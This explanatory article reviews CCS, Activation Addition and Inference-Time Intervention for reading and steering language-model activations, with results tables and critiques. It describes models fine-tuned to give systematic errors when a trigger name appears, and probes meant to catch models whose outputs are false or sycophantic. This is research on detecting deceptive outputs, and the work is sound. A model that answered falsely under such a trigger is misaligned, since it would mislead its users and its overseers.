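# The methods behind Representation Engineering: Contrast-Consistent Search, Activation Addition and Inference-Time Intervention

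## Reading truth from a model's activations: Contrast-Consistent Search

Representation Engineering (RepE) is a set of techniques for reading high-level concepts, such as honesty or harmfulness, from a language model's internal state, and for changing the model's output by altering that state. Zou and colleagues introduced the name in October 2023. Much of the technique came from three earlier methods: Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) in December 2022, Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) in June 2023, and Activation Addition (ActAdd), published as a blog post in May 2023 and as a paper that August.

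All four methods work on a language model's activations. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an activation, a long vector of numbers, for each token. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, the layers also share a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds its output to it.

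A direction is a vector in the space of activations along which some property of the text varies. If truth has a direction, the activations of true statements lie further along it than those of false ones. Researchers usually find a direction by training a linear probe, a classifier that scores a text by a weighted sum of its activations. This normally requires labelled examples. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds a direction without labels by identifying where a set of vectors varies most, whatever that variation represents.

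To read a property such as truth, a researcher projects an activation onto a direction and looks at the score, leaving the model's run unchanged. To change the property, the researcher adds a vector to the activations during the run and observes the output. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) explains that the best directions for reading and changing a property can differ when it is entangled with other features. The best direction for reading is perpendicular to the boundary between the two classes, while the best for changing moves a statement's activation to that of its negation. CCS is only a reading method, although the ITI team later tried using its direction for steering.

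### How CCS works

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) addresses two ways that training can lead a model to output falsehoods. A model that imitates human text will pick up common misconceptions, and a model that people reward for convincing answers may produce errors that those people cannot catch. In both cases, the activations can still carry information about what is true. An ordinary probe needs labels to find that information, but nobody can supply them when the questions are too hard for people. The paper's method replaces labels with a logical constraint. A statement and its negation cannot both be true, so a direction that represents truth should be consistent with this.

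The method begins with contrast pairs, each made up of two texts that are alike except for the property of interest. For example, the question "Are cats mammals?" gives the pair "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x+) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x−). One of them is true, but this step doesn't require knowing which. The experimenter runs the model on both texts and records the activation at the last token of each.

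The two activations differ because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and because one text is true and the other false. Only the second difference is of interest, so Burns and colleagues remove the first. They subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" activation, then do the same separately for the "No" texts. Both groups are now centred at zero, and the final word no longer separates them. One of the main criticisms of CCS depends on this step.

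Next comes a linear probe, p(x) = σ(θ·φ(x) + b). Here φ(x) is the centred activation, θ and b are the numbers to learn, and the sigmoid function σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The output stands for the probability that x is true. Training looks for the θ and b that make the following loss small, averaged over all pairs:

L = [p(x+) − (1 − p(x−))]² + min(p(x+), p(x−))²

The first term is the consistency loss and the second is the confidence loss. Suppose the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No". These should add up to 1 but add up to 1.1, so the consistency loss is 0.1², or 0.01. The smaller value is 0.2, so the confidence loss is 0.2², or 0.04, and the total loss is 0.05. A probe that gives 0.5 to everything has a consistency loss of zero but a confidence loss of 0.25. The confidence loss would not work alone either, since a probe could bring it to zero by calling every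 statement false.

To answer a question, CCS averages p(x+) and 1 − p(x−). In the example, the average is (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85, so the answer is "Yes". However, a consistent probe has the same loss if true and false are swapped, so training does not determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues sketch a way to settle this without labels, but in their experiments they scored both interpretations against the labels and kept the better one.

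### The first results

"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tests CCS on six models and ten datasets, which range from film reviews to common-sense reasoning, with about nine prompt wordings per dataset. One model, T0, was trained on nine of the ten datasets, so the averages exclude it. The baseline is zero-shot answering, which picks the answer to which the model assigns the higher probability. A calibrated version of this baseline shifts the threshold so that the predictions split evenly between the two answers.

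| Method | Mean accuracy (%) | Standard deviation across prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 62.8 | 6.9 |
| Calibrated zero-shot | 67.2 | 6.1 |
| CCS | 71.2 | 3.2 |
| Top principal component of pair differences | 70.1 | 4.1 |
| Probe trained with labels | 83.7 | 2.4 |

CCS beat calibrated zero-shot by four points overall, but the lead varied widely by model. It was almost 13 points on T5, nearly six on GPT-J, and about two on DeBERTa and UnifiedQA, while on RoBERTa CCS did worse than the baseline. The gap between CCS and the labelled probe shows how much usable information CCS left in the activations. The transfer results are better evidence that the direction is at least partly general. When Burns and colleagues tested a probe trained only on Amazon reviews across datasets, it averaged 71.8% accuracy, slightly above probes trained on the same dataset they classified.

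CCS was meant to recover a model's knowledge even when its output is false. To test this, the researchers put a series of wrongly answered questions before the prompt, hoping that the model would go on to give wrong answers. The prefix had little effect on most models, but it lowered UnifiedQA's calibrated zero-shot accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. People tend to remember this result, but a footnote in the paper reports that a prefix with correct answers had much the same effect. The drop may therefore come from the prompt's unfamiliar format rather than from the model imitating wrong answers. The robustness of CCS also depended on which activations it used. With activations from UnifiedQA's decoder, the half of the network that produces the output, the prefix lowered CCS accuracy from 81.0% to 73.5%.

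In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built a much better test of CCS. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". Then they trained probes on Alice's easy questions and applied them to Bob's hard ones. CCS recovered 54% of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance, and a probe trained with labels on the same contrast pairs recovered 75%. So the activations carried the right answer even when the model gave the wrong one, and CCS could recover some of it. But CCS is meant to be trained on all the examples at once, without a trusted subset, and it recovered 15% when trained that way.

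### Whether the loss matters

The table's fourth row shows a simpler method from the same paper. It subtracts the centred activation of each "No" text from that of its "Yes" partner, runs PCA on these differences, and classifies each pair by whether its difference is positive or negative along the top component. It uses neither a consistency term nor probabilities. RepE later adopted nearly the same step.

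PCA on the contrast pairs reaches 70.1% accuracy, against 71.2% for CCS. Scott Emmons concluded in 2023 that the contrast pairs account for most of CCS's performance and the new loss adds very little. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) largely supports this conclusion. In its experiments, CCS and PCA gave the same answer more often than two independent methods of equal accuracy would.

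A little algebra makes this less surprising. Let X and Y be the scores of the "Yes" and "No" texts along some direction. After centring, both average zero, and the variance that PCA maximises is

Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY]

The first two terms are large when the scores are far from zero, so they measure confidence. The last term adds to the total when the two scores have opposite signs, so it measures consistency. PCA on pair differences therefore favors roughly the same properties as the CCS loss, although its objective doesn't explicitly include them.

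CCS is only roughly equivalent to taking the top principal component, and in some cases its loss helps. Schouten and Bloem tested both methods on Llama-2-7b, using activations from the full stop after the answer. On a set of statements about cities, the top component scored 51% and the median CCS run scored 98%. On Amazon reviews, the scores were 53% and 93%. In both cases a lower component did contain the answer, so the top component had captured something else with more variance.

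In the same study, removing the confidence term reduced accuracy far more than removing the consistency term. On the film reviews, accuracy fell from 87% to 60% without the confidence term and to 81% without the consistency term. Blocking the "0.5 for everything" solution by other means didn't restore the accuracy. The confidence term pushes the probe towards directions along which the activations vary a lot, and in a well-made set of contrast pairs truth is often one of those. Schouten and Bloem replace the loss with an eigenvalue problem that optimises consistency relative to variance. It has an exact solution, so results no longer depend on the random starting point. It also ranks every direction, which serves as a check on the data. On COPA, a dataset about causes and effects, the top direction tracked whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant, and the second predicted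 the correct answer with 70% accuracy.

### Features other than truth

The most serious objection to CCS, of which COPA is a mild case, is that features other than truth can also minimize its loss. Farquhar and colleagues proved that this holds for any yes/no feature of the questions, such as whether a question mentions an animal. A probe could output p(x+) = 1 and p(x−) = 0 when the question mentions an animal, and the reverse when it doesn't. For an animal question, the consistency loss is [1 − (1 − 0)]² = 0 and the confidence loss is min(1, 0)² = 0. For any other question, the two losses are [0 − (1 − 1)]² = 0 and min(0, 1)² = 0. This probe achieves the lowest possible loss while detecting only whether a question mentions an animal.

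The theorem proves only that such probes exist. A linear probe on real activations may be unable to express them, or training may never find them, so Farquhar and colleagues tested what happens in practice. They gave film reviews to the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, adding the word "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. The label-free methods' accuracy on sentiment fell to chance. PCA sorted the reviews by the added word, as did a substantial share of the CCS runs, some of them perfectly. In a second experiment, they added a random opinion on each review from Alice, described as an expert whom everybody copies. The label-free methods then predicted Alice's opinion, though the researchers acknowledge that the probes may only have detected whether the word in her opinion matched the word in the answer. Probes trained with labels performed well in both experiments.

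Burns had already argued that few features in a model should behave like truth, so one could list them and pick out the model's own view. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there are only a few, because representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict internet text, and each of those sets of beliefs is as consistent under negation as the truth. Neither side gives a count of these features.

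Plain distractors like "Banana" are easier to deal with. Their effect doesn't fully cancel, even though the word appears in both halves of a pair. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya et al., 2024) suggests this is because a model may also represent combinations, such as "ends in 'positive' and contains 'Banana'", along separate directions. Subtracting one overall average from each half removes the average of these combinations but leaves a remainder that depends on the word. The paper's method first averages the two activations within each pair, which cancels truth and keeps what the texts share. It then clusters the pairs by that average and does the mean subtraction separately within each cluster. On Mistral-7B with random words added, this raised the accuracy of CCS from 53% to 77% and that of the principal-component method from 51% to 81%, compared with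 94% for a labelled probe.

They also found the distraction generally weaker than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. However, clustering did not reduce the effect of the prompt's wording. Telling the model that the answers came from a careful Professor Smith raised CCS's accuracy from 66% to 76%, and the figures were practically the same with clustering. Whatever truth-like feature the probe reads changes with the character described in the prompt.

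### Unbalanced labels

Burns and colleagues balanced every dataset so that "Yes" was right half the time, which requires labels. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, explains why the method works less well without this balance.

Suppose every true statement has a component of +1 along the truth direction and every false one has −1. If half the "Yes" texts are true, their mean along this direction is zero, and subtracting it changes nothing. If all the "Yes" texts are true, their mean is +1, and subtracting it moves them all to zero. The "No" texts are then all false, with a mean of −1, so they move to zero too. The subtraction was meant to remove only the effect of the word "Yes" or "No", but here it also removes the difference between true and false. If 80% of the "Yes" texts are true, their mean is +0.6,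 so the true ones end up at +0.4 and the false ones at −1.6. The true texts still score higher, but most of the data now lies close to zero, where a little noise flips the answer.

In practice CCS held up better than this suggests. Its performance fell considerably only once the split reached 20/80 on film reviews and 10/90 on a textual-inference dataset. But such imbalanced splits are likely in the intended applications, such as checking whether each of thousands of proposed plans is catastrophic.

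In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) trained probes on solutions to school maths problems and varied the share of correct ones. CCS and PCA did significantly worse with only correct solutions than with balanced data, as the argument from mean subtraction predicts. The argument also predicts failure with only incorrect solutions, but there both methods did as well as on balanced data or better, so mean subtraction can't fully explain the results.

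### Label-free elicitation in 2025 and 2026

The goal outlived the method. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, with Burns among them, dropped the probe and looked for consistency among the labels themselves. Their algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for a set of true/false labels that makes this score high:

U = α · (sum of log-probabilities of each label, given all the others) − (number of contradictions)

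The model computes the probabilities by predicting each label from a prompt that contains the other examples, and α sets the balance between the two parts of the score. The search starts from about eight random labels, then adds or revises one at a time. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally keeps one that doesn't. The model then trains on the finished labels. The first part of the score addresses the objection from Farquhar and colleagues by requiring the labels to fit together as one concept that the model can recognise, which is far stricter than requiring negation consistency.

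| Task | CCS (%) | ICM (%) | Human-made labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K: is this maths solution correct? | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| TruthfulQA: is this answer a misconception? | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Alpaca: which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |

The comparison favors ICM a little, because ICM fine-tunes the model while CCS only fits a probe to a frozen one, but the gap is wide. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, their blog post on ICM, Wen, Ankner and colleagues reported that an assistant built on Claude Haiku 3.5 without human labels outperformed a human-supervised one. In the revised paper, which used Claude 4 Sonnet, the two performed equally well on average. ICM fails when the model has no ready concept to find. For example, it did no better than guessing when the "better" of two poems was defined as the one that mentioned the sun.

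Some of the gains now look smaller. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that a prompt with a few randomly labelled examples already closes 53–93% of the gap between zero-shot prompting and prompting with correct labels. Using the model's own predictions as examples, and forcing them to be consistent, closes 83–100%. They also found that the TruthfulQA consistency rule leaked the true labels by grouping answers according to them, so one obvious answer could determine the rest. They could not reproduce ICM with the published code. On Alpaca, its labels reached about 75% accuracy and then fell to 46%. With some 30,000 training examples instead of 2,000, correct labels added about ten more points, a gain the label-free methods mostly missed.

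*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers one explanation of why such methods work. It treats coherence as regularisation that favours answers the pretrained model can describe briefly, which guards against overfitting when labels are scarce. On this account, the full training pipeline is semi-supervised because it still uses some labels.

Canavan and colleagues report the most negative results. They tested CCS, PCA, prompting methods and several hybrids on Llama 3.1 models under conditions closer to real use, and none was reliable. When the prompt said that somebody agreed with a maths solution, most methods lost over ten points. When the task was to judge whether politicians' statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods produced answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. On computer commands where at least 99% of the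 training examples were harmless, no label-free method scored above 0.75 at ranking harmless commands over malicious ones (0.5 is chance). A probe trained with labels on an easy, unrelated task, deciding which of two numbers is larger, scored 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with the smaller one. Failures like these could go unnoticed in deployment because the people who most need a label-free method have no labels to check it against.

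## Steering with the difference between two prompts: Activation Addition

Unlike CCS, Activation Addition (ActAdd) changes a model's activations. The vector it adds is the difference between the model's activations on two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". Computing this vector requires no labelled data or training.

### Earlier work on adding vectors

In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues showed that arithmetic on word vectors, the lists of numbers that a small network learns for each word, captures some of the words' meaning. Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". Researchers then found that similar arithmetic works inside image-generating networks. In 2016, Tom White made a "smile vector" by subtracting the average vector for unsmiling faces from the average for smiling ones. Adding it to another face made that face smile. White also noticed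 a problem that affects language models too. Women in the photo collection smiled more often than men, so the vector made faces less masculine until White balanced the two groups.

Early methods for steering language models relied on training. Plug and Play Language Models (Dathathri and colleagues, 2020) used a separate classifier for each attribute, such as positive sentiment, to push the activations towards that attribute. Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) used gradient descent to find a vector that made a frozen GPT-2 write a chosen sentence almost word for word. They could also change a sentence's sentiment by adding and subtracting such vectors, but each vector required a separate search.

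Alex Turner's group got the idea from studying a small network that had learned to find cheese in a maze. The researchers recorded the network's activations on the same maze with and without the cheese and took the difference. When they subtracted this "cheese vector" from its activations, the network behaved as if the cheese weren't there, although adding the vector had little effect. They then tried the same method on GPT-2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and described the results in a blog post in May 2023. The paper, *Activation Addition* by Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), followed in August.

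Readers of the post disagreed about how new the method was. One commenter thought ActAdd mostly adapted ideas that vision researchers had already explored. Dan Hendrycks, later the senior author of the RepE paper, commented as Dan H and asked for a fuller account of related work. He especially wanted a comparison with *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, a December 2022 paper that added and subtracted the changes fine-tuning makes to a model's weights. The post had discussed that paper in a footnote. Turner replied that task arithmetic requires fine-tuning and changes the weights, while ActAdd does neither, and he expanded the literature review. Hendrycks also wanted the two methods tested against each other, but the later comparisons in the ActAdd paper don't include task arithmetic.

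### How ActAdd works

Take the prompts "Love" and "Hate", layer 6 of GPT-2-XL's 48 layers, and a coefficient of 5. GPT-2 begins every text with a special marker. After the marker, "Love" is one token, but "Hate" is two, "H" and "ate". ActAdd first pads the shorter prompt with a space so that both have the same length. It then runs the model on each prompt, records the residual stream at every position just before layer 6, and subtracts:

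v = h(Love) − h(Hate)

This gives one vector per position. An activation depends only on the token at its position and the tokens before it, so the opening marker has the same activation in both runs and the first vector is zero. The second vector is the activation at "Love" minus the activation at "H", and the third is the activation at the space minus the activation at "ate".

Now the user enters "I hate you because". The model processes this as usual up to layer 6, where ActAdd replaces the activations h at the first positions with

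h + c·v

where c is the coefficient, here 5. The additions fall on the words "I" and "hate", and the model carries on from there. The words after them receive no addition of their own. The change reaches them through attention, the part of each layer that passes information from earlier tokens to later ones.

Without steering, the model continued, "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen." With steering, it continued, "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever." This example is flattering because the researchers chose it from 30 samples, whereas they chose each of the other examples in the post from three.

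The subtraction matters because an activation holds much besides the concept of interest, and subtracting a second prompt's activation removes whatever the two have in common. Adding "Love" alone, even with a coefficient of 10, produced rather unloving text. Even subtracting a blank prompt helped.

The paper's original subtitle, "Steering Language Models Without Optimization", refers only to how the vector is computed. Someone still has to find a pair of prompts that works, and Turner and colleagues chose the layer and the coefficient by grid search, trying many combinations. Coefficients between 3 and 15 were typical, and middle layers generally worked best. The researchers found most of their prompt pairs within minutes, and the same settings often worked for similar tasks on the same model.

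Some pairs failed for no obvious reason. After about an hour of trying, the team found no vector that made GPT-2-XL speak French. Large coefficients also had unpredictable effects. With "Anger" minus "Calm", a coefficient of 2,000 did not ruin the output, but a coefficient of 100 did for a pair of sentences about weddings. Part of the explanation is that each layer rescales the residual stream before using it, so once the added vector is much larger than everything else in the stream, increasing it further changes little. This accounts for the "Anger" result, but not for the wedding pair's failure at 100.

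### What the 2023 tests showed

The main experiments used a wedding vector. In one, Turner and colleagues subtracted the activations for an empty prompt from those for "weddings", set the coefficient to 1, and had GPT-2-XL continue the sentence "I went up to my friend and said". They generated 200 continuations of 40 tokens for each of the 48 layers and counted those that contained at least one of nine words, such as "bride" or "honeymoon". The vector worked at the first layer and worked best at layer 6, where over 90% of the continuations contained one of these words, compared with about 2% without steering. The effect is large, but a single "wedding" in 40 tokens was enough to count, and the experiment used only one opening sentence.

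A broader test measured how well the steered model predicted existing text. The researchers sampled 300,000 web documents, half of which contained wedding words, and compared the probability the model gave each token with and without the vector. Steering improved predictions on wedding-related documents, with larger gains on those containing more wedding words, and barely changed predictions on unrelated ones. In a sample of 500 documents, the tokens whose probability rose most were mainly about weddings.

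ActAdd seems to do more than insert a word into the prompt, although that alone could explain the rise in wedding words, since the steering prompt was "weddings". Adding activations before the first layer would amount to inserting a word. But the pair "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly" also steered the model towards weddings, even though both sentences contain the word. With "Anger" minus "Calm", vectors taken from layer 20 and added at that layer had a much more stable effect than vectors taken from the first layers, which mostly represent the words themselves. Some of the prompts' wording still appeared in the output. One continuation steered by the wedding sentences began "I'm going to talk about weddings a lot".

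Turner and colleagues consider this stronger evidence for directions than a probe can give. A probe shows that an activation contains information about a property, whereas steering shows that changing the activation changes the output. On one prompt, though, adding only the first 1,120 of the vector's 1,600 numbers produced more wedding talk than adding all of them, which is odd if the full vector is the model's own representation of weddings. So successful steering doesn't establish that GPT-2-XL has a single wedding direction.

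To look for side effects, the researchers tested the model on 29,774 fill-in-the-blank sentences from ConceptNet, a collection of general knowledge. The wedding vector barely changed how often the right word was among the model's top guesses. This is reassuring about that vector at that strength, but the test covered only single-token answers, and GPT-2-XL was too weak for any useful test of reasoning.

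When RepE appeared in October 2023, the published evidence for ActAdd consisted of these experiments and some informal trials on GPT-J and Llama-13B.

### The 2024 revision

The ActAdd figures that people now tend to quote come from a 2024 revision, retitled *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, which appeared too late to inform RepE. The revision added tests on the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model and the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3, which Meta released in April 2024.

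For the toxicity test, Turner and colleagues used 1,000 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark of how readily models produce toxic text. Disfluency measures how improbable the continuation is according to a language model, and relevance measures how well it fits the opening. The table includes two rival methods, FUDGE and PREADD. FUDGE uses a classifier to guide the choice of each token, and PREADD contrasts the model's predictions under different prompts.

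| Method | Toxicity | Disfluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, unsteered | .134 | 8.9 | .369 |
| OPT with ActAdd | .112 | 13.8 | .329 |
| OPT with a prompt | .200 | 54.3 | .294 |
| FUDGE | .128 | 22.1 | .329 |
| PREADD (best version) | .122 | 56.6 | .326 |
| LLaMA-3, unsteered | .114 | 6.3 | .391 |
| LLaMA-3 with ActAdd | .108 | 6.7 | .365 |

ActAdd cut OPT's toxicity by about 16%, but it raised disfluency by more than half. On LLaMA-3, disfluency rose only slightly, and toxicity fell by about 5%. The comparison with other methods is less reliable than the table suggests, because the researchers took the other methods' figures from earlier papers that had used different sampling settings, and PREADD's disfluency figure came from a different scoring model. Prompting did worse than no intervention, but this is weak evidence about current models because OPT wasn't trained to follow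 instructions.

In a second test, models had to continue 1,000 film reviews with the opposite sentiment. On OPT, ActAdd raised the success rate from 17.5% to 43.2% for turning positive into negative, and from 44.5% to 56.4% for the reverse. Turner and colleagues write that the only method to beat ActAdd at turning positive into negative produced much less fluent text. This is true of PREADD, which reached 63.1%, but their table also lists FUDGE at 53.2%, with less relevant text but a disfluency of 25.1, close to ActAdd's 24.2. For turning negative into positive, they report that ActAdd had the best result of any method, 66.9%, but this was with LLaMA-3, while the other methods ran on older models. On OPT, PREADD did better than ActAdd, again with much less fluent text.

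The revision also reports tests on a range of other topics, in which GPT-3.5 rated how relevant the text was to each. Relevance rose by roughly 5 to 20% for every topic except art.

### Averaging over many pairs

A vector from a single pair of prompts also captures differences unrelated to the intended property. If the difference for pair i is s + nᵢ, where s is the effect of the intended property and nᵢ is the effect of everything else that differs between the two texts, then averaging over N pairs gives s plus the average of the nᵢ. If the nᵢ are unrelated to one another, their average shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so 100 pairs reduce it to about a tenth. But anything that differs in the same way in every pair stays in the vector however many pairs are averaged, as happened with White's smile vector.

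In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues averaged the differences in activations over many pairs of examples with and without a behaviour, such as factual and hallucinated answers. They added the resulting vector at every position after the user's prompt, whereas ActAdd changes only the opening tokens. A positive coefficient strengthens the behaviour and a negative one weakens it. A related technique, mean-centring, needs no opposite examples. It averages the activations of texts that have the desired property and subtracts the average activation of ordinary text.

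Rimsky's group tested its method on Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had already fine-tuned. In the comments on *Steering Llama 2 with Contrastive Activation Additions*, a post about the method, readers argued about what the results meant. One was excited that steering had reduced sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, beyond what Meta's training had achieved. Another asked how anyone could know that fine-tuning couldn't do the same. The commenters proposed a fairer test in which only the layer that received the vector would be fine-tuned, on the same pairs, to see which method worked better.

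### Reliability and comparison with prompting

Steering was still unreliable with averaging. In 2024, Tan and colleagues found that a steering vector's effect varied widely between inputs, and that on some inputs it had the opposite of the intended effect. A vector that works strongly on most inputs and backfires on the rest still looks successful on average. Performance also differs greatly between models, so success on Llama 2 is weak evidence that steering will work on another model.

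Steering also had larger side effects in later tests than in the ConceptNet test. Cooper Stickland and colleagues measured how it affected answers to the complex questions of MT-Bench, a test of chat assistants. In some cases, quality fell by as much as it would from halving the model's pretraining compute. With contrastive activation addition, both GPT-4 and human raters judged open-ended answers to be worse when the coefficient was large.

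Prompting is the hardest baseline for steering vectors to beat. Turner and colleagues had argued that activation additions generalise prompting, since they take up no room in the context window and their strength can vary continuously, whereas a word is either in the prompt or not. They also hoped to influence properties that prompts cannot control. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting and fine-tuning with supervised steering vectors, linear probes, RepE's procedure for finding directions, and sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to break activations down into many separate features. Prompting steered best, followed by fine-tuning. At detecting whether a text contained a concept, however, the plain mean difference was among the best methods.

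## Shifting attention heads towards truthful answers: Inference-Time Intervention

A probe can find a direction that separates true statements from false ones even if the model doesn't use that direction when it writes. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) raised this doubt about CCS in *Inference-Time Intervention*, since the directions CCS finds might cause a model's truthful answers or only correlate with them. Their method, ITI, shifts activations along such directions while the model runs to test whether its answers become more truthful.

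Inference-Time Intervention started from a gap between what the open model LLaMA-7B represents internally and what it writes. On the TruthfulQA benchmark, a probe's accuracy at distinguishing true answers from false ones was about 40 percentage points higher than the model's accuracy when it wrote its own answers. The two figures aren't quite comparable, since a probe would be right half the time by guessing, while a model writing freely has no such baseline. Still, the activations contained information about truth that the model's answers didn't reflect.

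### What TruthfulQA measures

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, wrote 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model predicted seven years of bad luck. They had tried many of the questions on that model and dropped those it consistently got right. The best model they tested answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person, and larger models generally did worse than smaller ones.

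An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model could score 100% on truthfulness by always answering "No comment". The benchmark therefore also rates whether answers are informative, that is, whether they reduce the uncertainty the question raises. The main score in the ITI paper is the percentage of truthful answers multiplied by the percentage of informative answers, both judged by fine-tuned GPT-3 models. In an additional multiple-choice task, the model's probability for each candidate answer is computed separately, and the model scores a point if the true answer has the highest probability.

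### How ITI works

The attention part of each layer consists of several attention heads that work side by side. LLaMA-7B has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 in all. Each head compresses the residual stream into a much shorter vector, combines it with information from earlier tokens, and adds the result back to the stream:

x_new = x + Σₕ Qₕ · Attₕ(Pₕ x)

Here x is the residual stream. The matrix Pₕ maps it into the small space of head h, Attₕ brings in information from other tokens, and Qₕ maps the result back. ITI changes the vector between Attₕ and Qₕ.

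To find suitable heads, Li and colleagues turned TruthfulQA into 5,918 question-answer pairs labelled true or false. They ran the model on each pair, recorded every head's activation at the last token, and trained one linear probe per head. Many probes did no better than chance on held-out pairs, but the best, for a head in the 14th layer, reached 83.3% accuracy. A single probe trained on all the heads together reached only 84.4%.

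ITI selects the K heads with the most accurate probes. For each one it takes a direction θₕ of length 1 and the standard deviation σₕ of the activations along it. Then, at every token the model generates, it computes

x_new = x + Σₕ Qₕ · [Attₕ(Pₕ x) + α σₕ θₕ]

where θₕ is zero for all the other heads. After trying many combinations, Li and colleagues chose K = 48 and α = 15. If the activations of a head have a standard deviation of 0.2 along its direction, the shift is 15 × 0.2 = 3, which takes them far outside their usual range. LLaMA-7B turned out to be surprisingly robust to this, and even shifts of 20 standard deviations in random directions barely changed its behaviour.

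The added term doesn't depend on the input. Multiplying it by the fixed matrix Qₕ and summing over the heads gives one constant vector per layer:

b = α Σₕ σₕ Qₕ θₕ

Many network layers already add a constant of this kind, called a bias. Anyone with access to the weights can therefore store b as a bias and run the model as usual, with almost no extra computation. Li and colleagues published a Llama 2 model edited in this way. But such a model gets the same push on every question, including those it would have answered correctly anyway. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) describes a method that intervenes only on some inputs and adapts the strength, although there too the answers became less informative as the strength rose.

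### Results on TruthfulQA and beyond

The best-known ITI result is for Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B fine-tuned to follow instructions, whose score rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. The abstract calls this score truthfulness, but it is the product of the truthful and informative rates. For Alpaca, the product is close to the truthful rate, which rose from 32.7% to 66.6%. The gap is larger for Vicuna, another fine-tuned LLaMA, whose truthful rate rose from 55.6% to 88.6% while the product rose only from 51.5% to 74.0%. This means its informative rate fell from about 93% to 84%.

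Those experiments used half the questions to find the directions and the other half for testing. For a fairer comparison with other methods, Li and colleagues gave each method only 5% of the questions:

| LLaMA-7B | True × informative (%) | True (%) | Multiple choice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 30.5 | 31.6 | 25.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 36.1 | 47.1 | 24.2 |
| ITI | 43.5 | 49.1 | 25.9 |
| Few-shot prompting | 49.5 | 49.5 | 32.5 |
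| Few-shot prompting with ITI | 51.4 | 53.5 | 32.5 |

ITI scored higher than fine-tuning but lower than few-shot prompting, which puts example questions and answers before the new question. Adding ITI to few-shot prompting gained another 1.9 points, which is well within the noise, since ITI's score had a standard deviation of about five points across runs in a related experiment. Multiple-choice accuracy hardly changed for LLaMA-7B but rose by four to six points for Alpaca and Vicuna. ITI evidently changes what a model writes more than how it ranks answers it is given.

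Some of that change comes from the model declining to answer. The standard TruthfulQA prompt tells the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it is certain, and it did so more often as α increased. The combined score therefore rises with α at first and then falls. But many of the improvements are real corrections. Of the 22 questions about superstitions, eight answers went from false to true and none went the other way. For example, the model predicted bad luck for anyone who walks under a ladder before the shift, and answered that nothing happens after it. Another of the eight is less impressive, because the model stopped saying that stepping on a crack in the pavement breaks your mother's back but said instead that "you may break your leg."

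Li and colleagues call ITI minimally invasive, a description that fits some models better than others. In their tests on ordinary web text, ITI raised LLaMA-7B's next-token prediction loss from 2.16 to 2.48 and Vicuna's from 2.63 to 3.36. Vicuna's increase means that the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the correct next tokens fell by about half.

Lin and colleagues intended TruthfulQA only for models that had seen none of its questions, and they warned that giving a model examples would probably overstate its truthfulness elsewhere. ITI uses those questions to choose its heads, directions and settings. To test whether the effect carries over, Li and colleagues applied the same shift, without retuning, to three other benchmarks. Accuracy rose slightly on all three, from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU, a collection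 of exam-style questions. On the first two, the model chose between the true answer and a plausible false one written by GPT-4, so its score on Natural Questions was still close to the 50% expected from guessing.

### Which direction to push along

The experiment that bears most directly on the doubt about CCS compares different choices of θₕ. Li and colleagues tuned the strength for each direction separately:

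| Direction | α | True × informative (%) | True (%) | Multiple choice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.5 | 31.6 | 25.7 |
| Random | 20 | 31.2 | 32.3 | 25.8 |
| CCS | 5 | 33.4 | 34.7 | 26.2 |
| Probe weights | 15 | 34.8 | 36.3 | 27.0 |
| Mean difference | 20 | 42.3 | 45.1 | 28.8 |

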